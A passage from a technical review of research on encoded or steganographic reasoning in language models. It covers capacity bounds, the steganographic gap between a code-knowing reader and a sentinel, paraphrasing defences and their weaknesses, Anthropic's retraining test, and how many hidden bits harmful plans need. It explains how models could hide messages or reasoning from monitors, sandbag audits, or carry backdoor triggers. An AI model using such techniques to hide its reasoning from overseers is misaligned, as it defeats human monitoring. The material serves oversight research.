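apart from lucky guesses. Only $s$ measures the defence directly. Say $w$ is 50%, $s$ is 20% and $r$ is 40%. The recovery rate is then 4%, and with 30-bit strings the exact-recovery formula gives about 1 bit per answer. If training made the writer and the reader perfect, the rate would rise to 20% and the formula would give 5.3 bits, although the paraphraser had not changed. To support an upper bound on what better models could do, a researcher has to know which of the three factors made the rate low.

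Tailor and colleagues test the writer and reader separately, which they call rolewise decomposition. Their search program made no false matches when they checked 1,500 texts for unrelated messages. They also conclude that a fall in recovery cannot show whether a defence removed the message or only made it harder to decode, so they recommend checking both the text and the reader's answer before and after the defence.

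Under one of the rules Tailor and colleagues gave the writers, 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 texts were too short to hold the message, and another 46 were long enough but contained encoding errors. Most of that model's failures under this rule therefore occurred when it wrote the text.

A reader can fail to extract the hidden symbols or fail to turn them into a message. Tailor and colleagues also had two models do these steps one after the other on the 72 texts where better instructions had helped them. GPT-5.4-mini extracted the right symbols in 29 cases and Claude-Haiku-4.5 in 31. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini worked out the message in all 72 cases and Claude-Haiku-4.5 in 56. For GPT-5.4-mini, the whole difficulty was extracting the symbols, a narrow skill that training might well improve.

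### Encoding and reasoning at the same time

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used only prompting to test whether 34 models can work out an intermediate result and encode it at the same time, and whether they can do the encoding by itself.

In the reasoning test, a model had to answer an everyday question in ordinary text while solving an unrelated problem and hiding its working in that text. The problems were arithmetic expressions, long sums, equations and mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model, aiming for about 90% accuracy with open reasoning and about 30% with an immediate answer. He kept only the problems that the model solved with open reasoning and failed without it, where hidden reasoning could help most. A trial counted as a success if the hidden answer was correct, a monitor (Claude Sonnet 4.6) noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem in two controls. In one, it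 answered immediately. In the other, it first wrote 400 full stops, which gave it extra computation but no room for a message.

Five models took this test, with 50 trials for each of 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most combinations it was zero. Karpov also compared the covert condition with the full-stop condition problem by problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with full stops and none only covertly. The counts were 35 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 14 and 11 for GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT-5.4-mini result shows no sign of a benefit from the covert condition, but it doesn't clearly show that the condition was worse. A version of the test with a simpler encoding task gave similar results.

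The same five models could encode a message they were given directly. In a screening test with five texts per model, they reproduced 75% to 100% of a ten-character message, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced only 40% in a second version. In a larger test, all 34 models had to hide a sequence of numbers, with no problem to solve. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, encoding 92% of the numbers correctly in four-digit sequences and getting the entire sequence right 54% of the time. With eight single-digit numbers, it got every sequence right. The code changed at random from trial to trial, so the eight symbols could form any of about 1.8 million arrangements, which is nearly 21 bits in eight sentences. The monitor flagged only about 1% of its texts with single-digit numbers. Its accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences, to 12% per number at 50 digits.

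According to the abstract of *NEST*, the limit is the combined load of reasoning and encoding, "not raw channel capacity". A capacity estimate would therefore have greatly overstated what these models could do with the channel. But the estimate may remain valid for longer than the observed failure, because training could make models better at reasoning and encoding together without changing the channel.

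Karpov's results are lower bounds on ability. He tested only a few encodings, did no fine-tuning, and left out the Gemini models because he could not reliably turn off their internal reasoning. Some models also scored low because they refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the screening test, so its score of zero doesn't show how well it could encode. GPT-5.2 also refused often, but in 6 of 644 trials it declined the instruction and then partly followed it. Among the models that cooperated, average accuracy on the number sequences rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5.

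## Hidden information that the model itself can use

Capacity puts no limit on the reader's ability, so it also counts encrypted content. Suppose a trace contains a hint giving the correct letter for a four-option question, encrypted with a public key so that in practice only the holder of the private key can read it. By Shannon's definition the hint still carries 2 bits, but a real reader without the key can only guess.

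Shannon's definition can also give too low a figure. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem itself, so once the problem is known, the answer has zero entropy and a trace adds no information about it. Yet a real model solves many more problems with a trace than without one. The same is true of an intermediate step that a model works out from the prompt and hides. Testing whether hidden content matters therefore requires measuring how much a reader of limited ability gains from it. This gain can differ greatly from the amount a model is able to hide. In Karpov's NEST tests, models that could encode a ready-made message hardly ever gained anything by hiding their reasoning.

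### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), and Anwar and colleagues build on it. Let $Q$ be a question, $A$ its right answer and $Z$ a trace. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of readers, such as everything a particular model can do with a limited amount of computation. Each reader $d$ in the family turns what it sees into a probability for every possible answer. The usable entropy of the answer is the average surprise of the best reader in the family:

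$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q)=\inf_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 d[Q](A)\big]$$

Usable information is the amount by which the trace reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to A\mid Q)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q,Z)$$

Suppose that without the trace, the best reader gives each of four options a probability of 25%, so its average surprise is 2 bits. With the trace, it gives one option 80% and divides the rest evenly among the other three, and that option is right 80% of the time. Its average surprise falls to 1.04 bits, so the trace contains 0.96 bits of usable information for this family of readers.

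If the family includes every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. The definition requires the family to include readers that ignore the trace, so a useless or confusing trace has zero usable information rather than a negative amount.

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Decrypting the hint in the four-way question adds no Shannon information, but it raises the usable information for a reader without the key from zero to 2 bits.

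### The steganographic gap

Comparing probabilities across different language models is unreliable, because they depend on each model's style, and overseers usually care about something more concrete, such as accuracy. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace surprise with a utility function $u(a,c)$, the value of giving response $c$ when the right answer is $a$. The best achievable average utility is

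$$U^u_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(A,d[Q])\big]$$

and the generalised usable information is how much the trace adds to it:

$$I^u_{\mathcal V}(Z\to A\mid Q)=U^u_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q,Z)-U^u_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Q)$$

If utility is accuracy, the trace in the four-way example is worth 55 percentage points, since the reader goes from 25% to 80%.

The steganographic gap compares this gain for the reader who knows the code with the gain for the sentinel, the trusted model that doesn't:

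$$\Delta = I_{\text{reader}}-I_{\text{sentinel}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{reader}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{reader}}}$$

Suppose the same trace takes the sentinel from 25% to 36%, a gain of 11 points. The gap is then 44 points and the normalised gap $\tilde\Delta$ is 0.8, so four fifths of the trace's benefit is available only to the reader. A normalised gap of 1 means the sentinel gains nothing.

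These points do not convert to bits at a fixed rate. On a yes-or-no question, one hidden bit can raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. On a question with 1,024 equally likely answers, one bit cuts the candidates to 512 and raises accuracy from about 0.1% to 0.2%. A single bit that settles an important decision produces a large gap, while thousands of hidden bits unrelated to the task produce none.

### Experiments with known codes

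Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on traces in which they had planted codes. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote traces for maths problems, multiple-choice questions and a puzzle about repeated coin flips. The sentinel saw each trace with a random share of its words enciphered using a basic cipher, while the reader saw the original. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. The set-up almost guarantees the two endpoints, because the reader never had to decode anything, but the test does show that the measure responds gradually to partial concealment.

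A more realistic test used reinforcement learning on the coin-flip puzzle, where the model must track which side is up. One version of the model learned to reason normally, one with two code words and one with four. The normalised gap was 0.92 with the four-word model as reader and the normal model as sentinel, because the trace raised the reader's accuracy by 52 points and the sentinel's by about 4. When the two-word model was the sentinel, it gained 37 points from the same traces, and the gap was only 0.29. With the two-word model as reader and the normal model as sentinel, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two of the reader's code words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so the number of unknown words would have been a poor predictor of the gap.

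Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while writing programs with a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger. The auditing task was to recover the secret input from the trace. The gap grew as the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, and it was smaller with a GPT-4.1 sentinel than with a GPT-5 sentinel. One explanation they offer for the smaller gap is that models from the same family can partly decode each other's text.

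Some codes produce no gap. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B summarized loan applications and then decided each case from its summary alone. The applicant's nationality determined the outcome in the training data, but the reward penalized any mention of it. The model learned to convey the outcome through the summary's tone, and its decisions were about 90% accurate, compared with 70% for the rule the bank was supposedly using. The base model, without this training, served as the sentinel and did just as well from the tone, with both models predicting the decision correctly 88% of the time.

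The normalised gap for this task was −1.00, because the sentinel started from a lower score and gained about 22 points from the summary, while the reader gained 11. When the task was to name the nationality, neither model gained anything, and the reported gap was 0.00. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was public, since any capable model could read it. A gap of zero means only that the sentinel can use the information as well as the reader can, so a person skimming the summaries might still not notice that tone was deciding the cases. The researchers also note that in an earlier version of this experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), much longer training replaced the public code with a private one that produced a positive gap.

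A paraphraser can close the gap either by destroying the information the reader uses or by making it available to the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip traces, rewarding it for a low gap and penalizing it whenever the reader's answer changed, which pushed it towards the second option. The sentinel's gain rose substantially, the reader's stayed about the same, and the gap almost disappeared. A paraphraser trained only on task performance and on preserving the answer did not have this effect. The first paraphraser had in effect learned to translate the code, which was possible because the researchers had a reader that knew the code and could score each attempt. An overseer who suspects a code but doesn't know it may not have such a reader.

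### Dependence on the task and the sentinel

The same trace can have a large gap for one auditing task and none for another. The cipher in the first experiment changed letters but not digits. A sentinel could therefore still get the answer to a maths problem from an enciphered trace, and the gap stayed near zero, unless the researchers also spelled out the mathematics in words. Anwar and colleagues also inserted remarks about being tested into some of the traces. When the task was to detect these remarks, the gap rose sharply with the amount of cipher. An auditor who checked only the maths answers would have missed the hidden remarks. The gap also doesn't measure information that the reader will act on only after the audit.

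The result also depends on how capable the sentinel is. A weaker sentinel may gain more than the reader from a plain trace because it does worse without the trace. This happened with a 3-billion-parameter sentinel in the cipher experiment, where the gap was negative when few words were enciphered. When the sentinel in the coin-flip puzzle had more tokens to reason about the trace, it worked out the code words more often and the gap fell.

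Researchers can only estimate the best achievable performance of either model, usually by prompting it. If they underestimate the sentinel, they will overestimate the hidden information. In one experiment, the sentinel scored 48% on loan summaries with information hidden in their formatting, which gave a gap of 52 points. The summaries looked unlike the ones it had trained on, so it accepted every applicant. When Anwar and colleagues let it first rewrite each summary in its own style, it scored 65%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points. If researchers underestimate the reader, they will underestimate the hidden information, and a reader that knew about the audit might deliberately do badly to hide its advantage.

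### Rewording the traces of ordinary models

For an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the traces contain a code. The usual test is to reword them and see whether the model does worse. In the 2023 test by Lanham and colleagues, the paraphraser received only the beginning of a trace, and the model continued from the reworded version. Rewording the whole trace would have shown little, since the last sentences nearly always state the answer. The paraphraser also didn't receive the question, so it couldn't solve the problem itself.

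The test could not have found much on most of the questions. Traces averaged four sentences, and on seven of the eight question sets they raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it. Accuracy rose substantially only on AQUA-RAT, from 28% to 43%, and a hidden code might have explained that gain.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose puzzles on which a small model scored below 20% without a trace and above 90% with one. Their measure, which they call paraphrasability, uses the probability $p$ that the model gives to its own original answer, before and after GPT-4o-mini rewords the trace:

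$$\text{Para}=\frac{\log p_{\text{reworded}}-\log p_{\text{original}}}{-(\log p_{\text{reworded}}+\log p_{\text{original}})}$$

A score near zero means the rewording made little difference, and a score near −1 means the model's confidence depended on the exact wording. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on traces rewritten with a fixed codebook, using 5,000 traces per puzzle. They report that their measures, including paraphrasability, could identify this model and distinguish it from models with other faults.

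The score is hard to interpret as an amount. A fall in probability from 90% to 30% gives −0.84, and a fall from 99% to 90% gives −0.83, although the first would matter far more in practice. The score can also miss a hidden code, a weakness that Lanham and colleagues avoided. If a trace openly states its answer before it ends, a good paraphrase will too, and the score will be close to zero even if the model needed a hidden code to reach that answer.

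### Anthropic's retraining test

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes a more demanding test by Fabien Roger, who co-authored the 2023 planted-message study. He wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to encode reasoning in its wording. He collected 10,000 of its traces that had led to correct answers to maths problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them in a standard style. He then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, one to imitate the original traces and the other to imitate the reworded ones. Both copies then solved new problems, writing their own full traces.

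If the original traces contained a useful code and the paraphraser destroyed it, only the first copy could learn the code, so the second should solve fewer problems. Roger chose this indirect method because rewording a model's trace while the model is still writing may distract it. In an exploratory test, asking the model to split its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy by 7%.

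On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies had almost the same accuracy. The results were slightly worse when the paraphraser rewrote each trace in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent. Four weaker base models were much less accurate, but again their accuracy hardly depended on which traces they had learned from.

Anthropic also reports that a copy trained to answer with an empty trace did poorly, as did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The model therefore needed the content of its traces, not just more tokens. Deleting 5% of the words in the traces at random before training lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. The loss was about the same for reworded traces, so it probably came from the difficulty of learning from broken text rather than from damage to a fragile code.

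### Roger's factor of five

Two equal scores do not rule out encoded reasoning if the paraphraser left most of the code in place. In the forum discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger suggested a way to allow for this. Suppose the code is worth $E$ points of accuracy and the paraphraser removes a share $r$ of that benefit. The observed difference between the two copies is then

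$$g=rE\quad\Rightarrow\quad E=\frac gr$$

From reading the reworded traces, he judged that the paraphraser must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and content ($r\ge 0.2$). The code's contribution is then at most five times the observed difference. That limit was about 7 points in this case, which implies an observed difference of about 1.4 points. The traces as a whole contributed more than 50 points. He said a difference of 5 points on a future model would worry him greatly, because five times that could be half of what the trace contributes.

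The 20% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If the paraphraser removed only 8% of the benefit, the same 1.4 points would allow a contribution of 17.5 points. Sampling error could also raise the limit. With 1,500 answers, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the true difference could be as large as about 4 points at 95% confidence, which would raise the limit to about 20 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller because both copies answered the same questions.

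The calculation also assumes that visible and hidden reasoning contribute separately to accuracy. Roger acknowledged that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points. In that case, a model could do much of its reasoning in code, but removing the coded part would reduce accuracy only slightly because the visible part would be enough to solve the problem.

### Objections from both directions

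Anwar and colleagues argue that neither outcome of the retraining test has a clear interpretation. Equal scores could mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it, or that the base model could not learn the code from a limited number of examples. Unequal scores could mean that the paraphraser removed a code, damaged ordinary reasoning, or produced text that was harder to learn from.

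The base model has difficulty learning the code, which adds a second unknown to Roger's formula. If the first copy learns only a share $t$ of the code's benefit, then $g=trE$. With $t=0.5$ and $r=0.2$, the contribution could be ten times the observed difference instead of five. Comparing the first copy with the model that wrote the traces would give some idea of whether the copy missed any of the benefit, although the two could also differ for other reasons.

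To test the paraphraser, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide one bit, a loan applicant's nationality, in a summary and to decode it. They used six simple codes, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, and the model decoded all of them perfectly before any paraphrasing. They then paraphrased the summaries using a prompt adapted from Anthropic's. This completely removed one of the wording codes, but accuracy on the other five stayed between 84% and 100%. If acceptances and rejections are equally common and errors are symmetric, 84% accuracy corresponds to 0.37 bits out of 1. For four of the six codes, accuracy fell by at most 4 percentage points, or 8% of the 50-point gap between perfect decoding and guessing, well below the 20% that Roger assumed.

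A harsher prompt disrupted the formatting and wording codes much more, but accuracy on the meaning codes was still 95% and 100%, as expected from the theory of the ideal paraphraser. It also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the milder prompt. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly ones but kept the same figure, which made the applicant's costs twelve times as high. Summaries with no code also became worse evidence. A model judging them was more likely to accept any applicant, and its accuracy on applications that should have failed fell from 67% to 59%. A positive result from a retraining test with this paraphraser could therefore reflect such damage.

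A code can carry information even when its reader scores badly. After the harsher prompt, the reader of one wording code was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On a balanced set of cases, reversing every answer would have made it right 62% of the time, so the code still carried about 0.04 bits.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes before rewording, ranging from 27 to 52 points. This was a favourable test of the measure, because the researchers knew what was hidden and could choose a task that depended on it. Anwar and colleagues say that codes arising in reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to disrupt than ones planted by fine-tuning. They also say that a maths trace probably leaves less room for hiding information in its meaning than a loan summary does.

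Roger had already addressed some of these points in 2025. In the original post, he acknowledged that the paraphraser may not remove a code and that rewording may make traces harder to learn from. He tried to limit the first problem by sampling the rewording at random and imposing standard formats, and the second by choosing very common formats. In the discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, one commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it when paraphrasing. Roger replied that he would be very surprised by this, but agreed that another paraphraser would be worth trying. He was more concerned about codes in the meaning, which the test cannot detect, and could only guess that they were as rare as codes in the wording.

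The commenter who raised the point about Claude 3.5 Sonnet also asked why maths would lead a model to hide anything. Roger answered that developers do a lot of reinforcement learning on maths, and that plain English may be an inefficient way to reason. If training favours efficiency, a model could develop a compressed private code for maths even though nothing in the training penalizes honest reasoning.

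### System cards in 2026

Anthropic used the retraining test in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and the tests run on it. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April that no other leading developer had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* came out on April 7, 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, models trained on original and on reworded traces each solved about 86.4% of maths problems at the first attempt. If the test again used 1,500 answers, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. A hidden code would have given the same result if it survived the paraphraser and was easy to learn.

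### What equal scores imply about bits per token

Equal scores on original and reworded traces are evidence against the hypothesis that much of the model's success on maths comes from a code that the paraphraser destroys and the base model can learn. They do not set an upper bound on how many bits the traces carry.

To see how weak the connection is, suppose that on some problems the model narrows the answer to two equally likely candidates, and one hidden bit then picks the right one. On each such problem, the bit adds half a correct answer on average. If the observed difference is 1.4 points and the paraphraser removes the whole code, this happens on 2.8% of problems, so traces carry an average of 0.028 useful hidden bits. For traces of 10,000 tokens, that is about three millionths of a bit per token.

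The same traces could contain any number of hidden bits that don't affect the answer. At Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 0.012 bits per token, 10,000 tokens could carry 120 bits even after paraphrasing, over 4,000 times as many as the example needs. A note recording the model's estimate of whether it is being tested would use some of that capacity without changing the maths score. The retraining test would give the same result with or without the note.

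Even hidden bits that concern the problem may go undetected. A model might encode a check on its arithmetic that it also writes out in plain words, so losing the encoded version would not hurt its performance. Planting random messages avoids this problem because the reader has no other way to learn them. But a planted-message test measures how much a known code can carry, not whether an ordinary model uses one. Retraining tests address that question only for the tasks they cover, and most of the published evidence from them concerns maths.

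## Whether a small bound rules out dangerous covert reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless". The argument for this has four premises:

1. The measured rate limits every code the model could use.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the trace often enough, and the model continues from the rewritten text.
3. The hidden bits that survive are too few for the task that overseers fear.
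4. The model has no other path for the same reasoning.

If all four premises are true, a model that has to think at length about something harmful must do so in plain words that an overseer can read. The first premise is true only if researchers can build codes at least as good as the model's own, and the fourth is false if the model can do the reasoning without writing it down. The other two depend on how often the developer paraphrases and how many bits a harmful act takes, neither of which is included in the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

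### From a rate to a total

At four bytes per token, 3 bits per kilobyte allows 12 hidden bits in a trace of 1,000 tokens, 120 in 10,000 and 12,000 in a million. Four bytes is about right for software agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. *FC-SWE* (2026), which presents a way to train them, uses a calibrated ratio of 4.0964 characters per token.

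*SHERLOC* (2026) presents an agent that searches code for the places that need repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, the agent wrote an average of 19,500 tokens of reasoning per problem. At the 2023 limit, that much text could carry 234 hidden bits.

The literature on agents reports much larger token counts, but most are unsuitable for this calculation. *FC-SWE* reports between 3.15 and 13.57 million tokens per task for agents that solve 50% to 60% of the problems. At 0.012 bits per token, that would be 38,000 to 163,000 hidden bits. However, the counts cover several attempts at each problem, and they include the same text again each time the agent rereads it, even though rereading adds no hidden information. They also include a lot of text that the agents did not write, such as source files and error messages.

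*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements on eight leading models in which token counts varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same task, though most of the tokens were input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) averages token counts over four runs of each problem, which makes sense for estimating costs. A limit on hidden information should instead use the longest trace the developer allows. A run ten times as long as *SHERLOC*'s average could carry 2,340 bits.

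The length of a message that fits in a given number of bits depends on how well the writer compresses it. At eight bits per character, 12,000 bits hold 1,500 characters. But the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat had only 0.61 bits of entropy per byte, so a writer that compressed its message using such a model's predictions could in principle fit nearly 20,000 characters, or over 3,000 words, into the same 12,000 bits. In encoded reasoning, the writer and reader are the same model, so the reader can use the same predictions to decode the message. Compressing text this well without outside software would still be very hard for a model.

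The context window also limits how much hidden information an agent can use at one time. If the window holds 100,000 tokens, the agent can have at most 1,200 hidden bits in view, even if the whole job takes a million tokens. It could copy the most useful bits forward into new text, but each copy would take up capacity that could have held a new result.

### Messages and chains of reasoning

The total number of hidden bits a trace can carry is the right figure for a message that exists before the writing starts, such as a stolen password, because the writer can spread the message over the whole trace and the reader can decode it at the end. But in reasoning, each step needs the result of the last one, so the model has to encode one hidden result in the trace before it can work out the next.

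Suppose each hidden step produces a 30-bit result that the model cannot work out again from the visible text. At 0.012 bits per token, sending one such result through the paraphraser takes 2,500 tokens. A million-token trace can therefore carry 12,000 hidden bits, or at most 400 results, and an agent that writes 19,500 tokens could hide at most seven.

Without hidden messages, a model can perform only about as many consecutive steps as it has layers before some of the work has to appear in the text. According to Roger and Greenblatt, a model that was good at hiding information could in principle extend this to the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. With 100 layers and a million tokens, that is 100 million consecutive steps. If the model can pass along only 400 hidden results, the longest hidden chain is about 40,000 steps, which is 2,500 times shorter.

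The limit of 400 steps assumes that the model must hide 30 bits per step. If it only has to remember which side of a coin is up, it needs one bit per step, and 12,000 bits would be enough for 12,000 steps. If it can work out 25 of the 30 bits again from the prompt, it needs to hide only five, and 12,000 bits would allow 2,400 steps. The bound is most restrictive for reasoning that has to keep track of a lot of new information, such as a long search in which the model must remember which approaches have failed and why.

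These numbers are upper bounds, and a real model today would probably manage far fewer steps. In Karpov's tests, current models gained almost nothing from hidden reasoning, even without a paraphraser.

### How often the paraphraser has to act

The limit of 400 also assumes that every hidden result passes through the paraphraser before the model uses it. In practice, the model reads its own original words until the next rewrite. If the developer rewrites the trace every $k$ tokens, the model can pass itself up to

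$$r_{\text{before}}\,k$$

hidden bits within each piece, where $r_{\text{before}}$ is the capacity per token without paraphrasing. Only the information that has to last beyond the rewrite is subject to the lower rate, $r_{\text{after}}$.

The gap between the two rates can be large. The numbers below use 0.81 bits per token for $r_{\text{before}}$, the reliable rate of the model trained in 2026 to hide 128-bit secrets, and 0.012 for $r_{\text{after}}$, the 2023 limit.

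| Tokens between rewrites | Hidden bits within a piece | 30-bit results within a piece | Hidden bits that survive the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 81 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 810 | 27 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 270 | 120 |

With a rewrite every 1,000 tokens, a million-token trace could contain 27,000 hidden results instead of 400. These results would form separate chains of 27, and the model could carry only 12 hidden bits from one chain to the next. The 2026 model had learned to hide random messages rather than reasoning, so these figures describe what the channel would allow, not what any known model can do.

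Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that the last result in a chain may not need hiding. If paraphrasing is infrequent, a model can finish its hidden steps before the next rewrite and then state the conclusion in plain words. The paraphraser destroys the hidden steps but keeps the conclusion, which is part of the text's meaning. For example, an agent might use hidden reasoning to work out which of several designs would be easiest to break into later, then write that it will use the third design because it is the simplest. Both the decision and the stated reason would look ordinary to an overseer. A low rate of hidden information after paraphrasing would not rule this out, because no hidden information has to survive the rewrite.

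Rewriting every sentence would leave very little room for such a chain, but it takes extra computation and time. Sheffield and colleagues discuss having the paraphraser rewrite the whole trace after each step or every few steps, which forces the model to process the new text from the beginning. If a developer did this every 100 tokens, the paraphraser would write about 2 million tokens for a trace of 20,000. Rewriting only the newest piece would reduce this to about 20,000 tokens and let the model keep its stored results for the earlier text, but the model would still have to stop and wait 200 times. Sheffield and colleagues expect developers to use frequent paraphrasing sparingly, if at all, perhaps for important security work or in a trusted monitor.

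Frequent rewriting may also make the reasoning worse. Splitting a trace into blocks already lowered accuracy in Anthropic's exploratory test. Sheffield and colleagues also cite work by von Recum and colleagues (2026) in which rewording moderately reduced performance, for example because it removed words that express doubt. High-entropy words such as "wait" and "but" can carry the most hidden information, and the model may also need them to reason well. Training a model to continue from paraphrased text might reduce this loss, but it would also let the model adapt its code to the paraphraser.

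The developer also has to reword everything else the agent writes and later reads, including notes, file names, commands and code. Programs are hard to reword safely, and Roger and Greenblatt say it is unclear how far their results transfer to more complex material such as code and scientific papers. An agent that hides a result in a program could read it back thousands of tokens later, however often the developer paraphrases its trace.

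### How many bits harm needs

In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration, a few bits of hidden information were enough to change a model's behaviour. The model opened with one of 18 coded sentences, a choice that can carry at most 4.2 bits, and matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that answered directly. The 80% is an average over six training runs, including two in which the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

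Even 4.2 bits is more than this task required. The opening sentence identified an election, but the answer depended only on whether the user was liberal or conservative, which is one bit. If the two are equally common and the errors are symmetric, being right 80% of the time takes only

$$1-H_2(0.8)\approx 0.28\ \text{bits}$$

per answer. At 3 bits per kilobyte, about 25 tokens have room for that on average, and 350 tokens have room for all 4.2 bits. A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would therefore not rule out this kind of flattery in a trace of ordinary length.

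Other small amounts of information could matter more. One bit can record whether the model thinks it is being tested, and twenty bits can identify one file among a million. Encoding a 128-bit encryption key would take about 10,700 tokens at the 2023 limit, roughly half the reasoning that *SHERLOC*'s agent wrote for an average problem.

Some harmful tasks seem to need much more reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues give the examples of starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside an AI company, doing well in training in order to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. They argue that these tasks require a lot of consecutive reasoning. A planner can consider many strategies in parallel but eventually has to choose one, look for its weaknesses and revise it. They accept that a model could do some bad things without much hidden reasoning of this kind.

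The length of a plan is a poor guide to how many hidden bits it needs. If a model already knows about 1,000 workable plans, ten bits are enough to choose one. If it can work out the next move from the situation it sees, it may need to remember only that it is following the plan. A plan is hard to hide when it depends on many discoveries that each took a lot of thought, because the model would have to either store those discoveries or make them again. The trace has to carry only the bits that the model reading it can't work out for itself, and that number will probably fall as models improve.

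Researchers have proposed directly measuring how many bits a dangerous task requires. They would have models attempt the task, or a safe substitute, while strictly limiting how many bits the models can pass forward, and find the limit at which the models begin to succeed. There seem to be no published results from such a test. It would have the same weakness as a test with planted messages. If a model fails with 200 bits, that shows at most that this model, with these instructions, needed more. A better model might succeed with 50, and a model that recognized the test might fail on purpose.

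### When an average hides a whole message

Even if a task needs more bits than the average allows, the message can still get through. Suppose a 30-bit message arrives whole one time in ten and is completely scrambled the other nine times. The exact-recovery formula gives

$$30-H_2(0.1)-0.9\log_2(2^{30}-1)\approx 2.5\ \text{bits}$$

A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte is an average, so it allows a 30-bit message that has a 10% chance of arriving in each kilobyte of text. The whole message could arrive in the first kilobyte rather than needing at least ten. A writer that repeats the message once per kilobyte has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 44, or about 11,000 tokens. Repeating it also gives an overseer more chances to notice.

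Computer-security researchers have met the same problem when measuring how much a program reveals about a secret. Many of them use a measure called min-entropy leakage, which depends on the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before seeing the text $Y$, the best guess is the most probable message. Afterwards, it is the most probable message given that text. The two chances of success are

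$$V(M)=\max_m p(m),\qquad V(M\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\max_m p(m\mid y)$$

and the leakage is the number of times the chance has doubled:

$$L=\log_2\frac{V(M\mid Y)}{V(M)}$$

A reader's chance of guessing a random 30-bit message, $V(M)$, is about one in a billion. If the message arrives whole one time in ten, the chance of guessing it from the channel's output, $V(M\mid Y)$, is about 0.1, and the leakage is 26.7 bits. A channel that always reveals 2.5 bits of the message and nothing else has the same Shannon capacity, but its leakage is only 2.5 bits, and the reader's chance of guessing the whole message is about one in 190 million. An overseer who fears that one specific secret will get out should be far more worried about the first channel.

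This also changes how to interpret a failed test. After 256 failures to recover a 30-bit message, the exact-recovery formula gave a limit of only 0.26 bits per answer. That limit corresponds to a success rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, the min-entropy leakage is about 23.6 bits, because a 1.2% chance of recovering the message is more than ten million times better than a blind guess.

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the reader gets one guess, but a reader with a partly recovered password might be able to try thousands. It also treats all messages as equally important. If a model passes many small results to itself over a long trace, the average rate may be the better measure, because the model's reasoning depends on most of those results arriving.

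### The small message criterion

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) makes a more general objection to judging security by capacity. A covert channel is a means of communication that a computer system's designers did not intend. The paper's simplest example is a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first moment and only noise from then on. Its capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run average, but it can still transmit any secret of up to 100 bits in full.

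In another of their examples, the channel never becomes noisy but keeps slowing down. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. After $n$ bits the average rate is

$$\frac{n}{2^n-1}$$

which tends to zero, so the capacity is again zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 units of time. The square root law describes a milder case of the same thing in hidden text.

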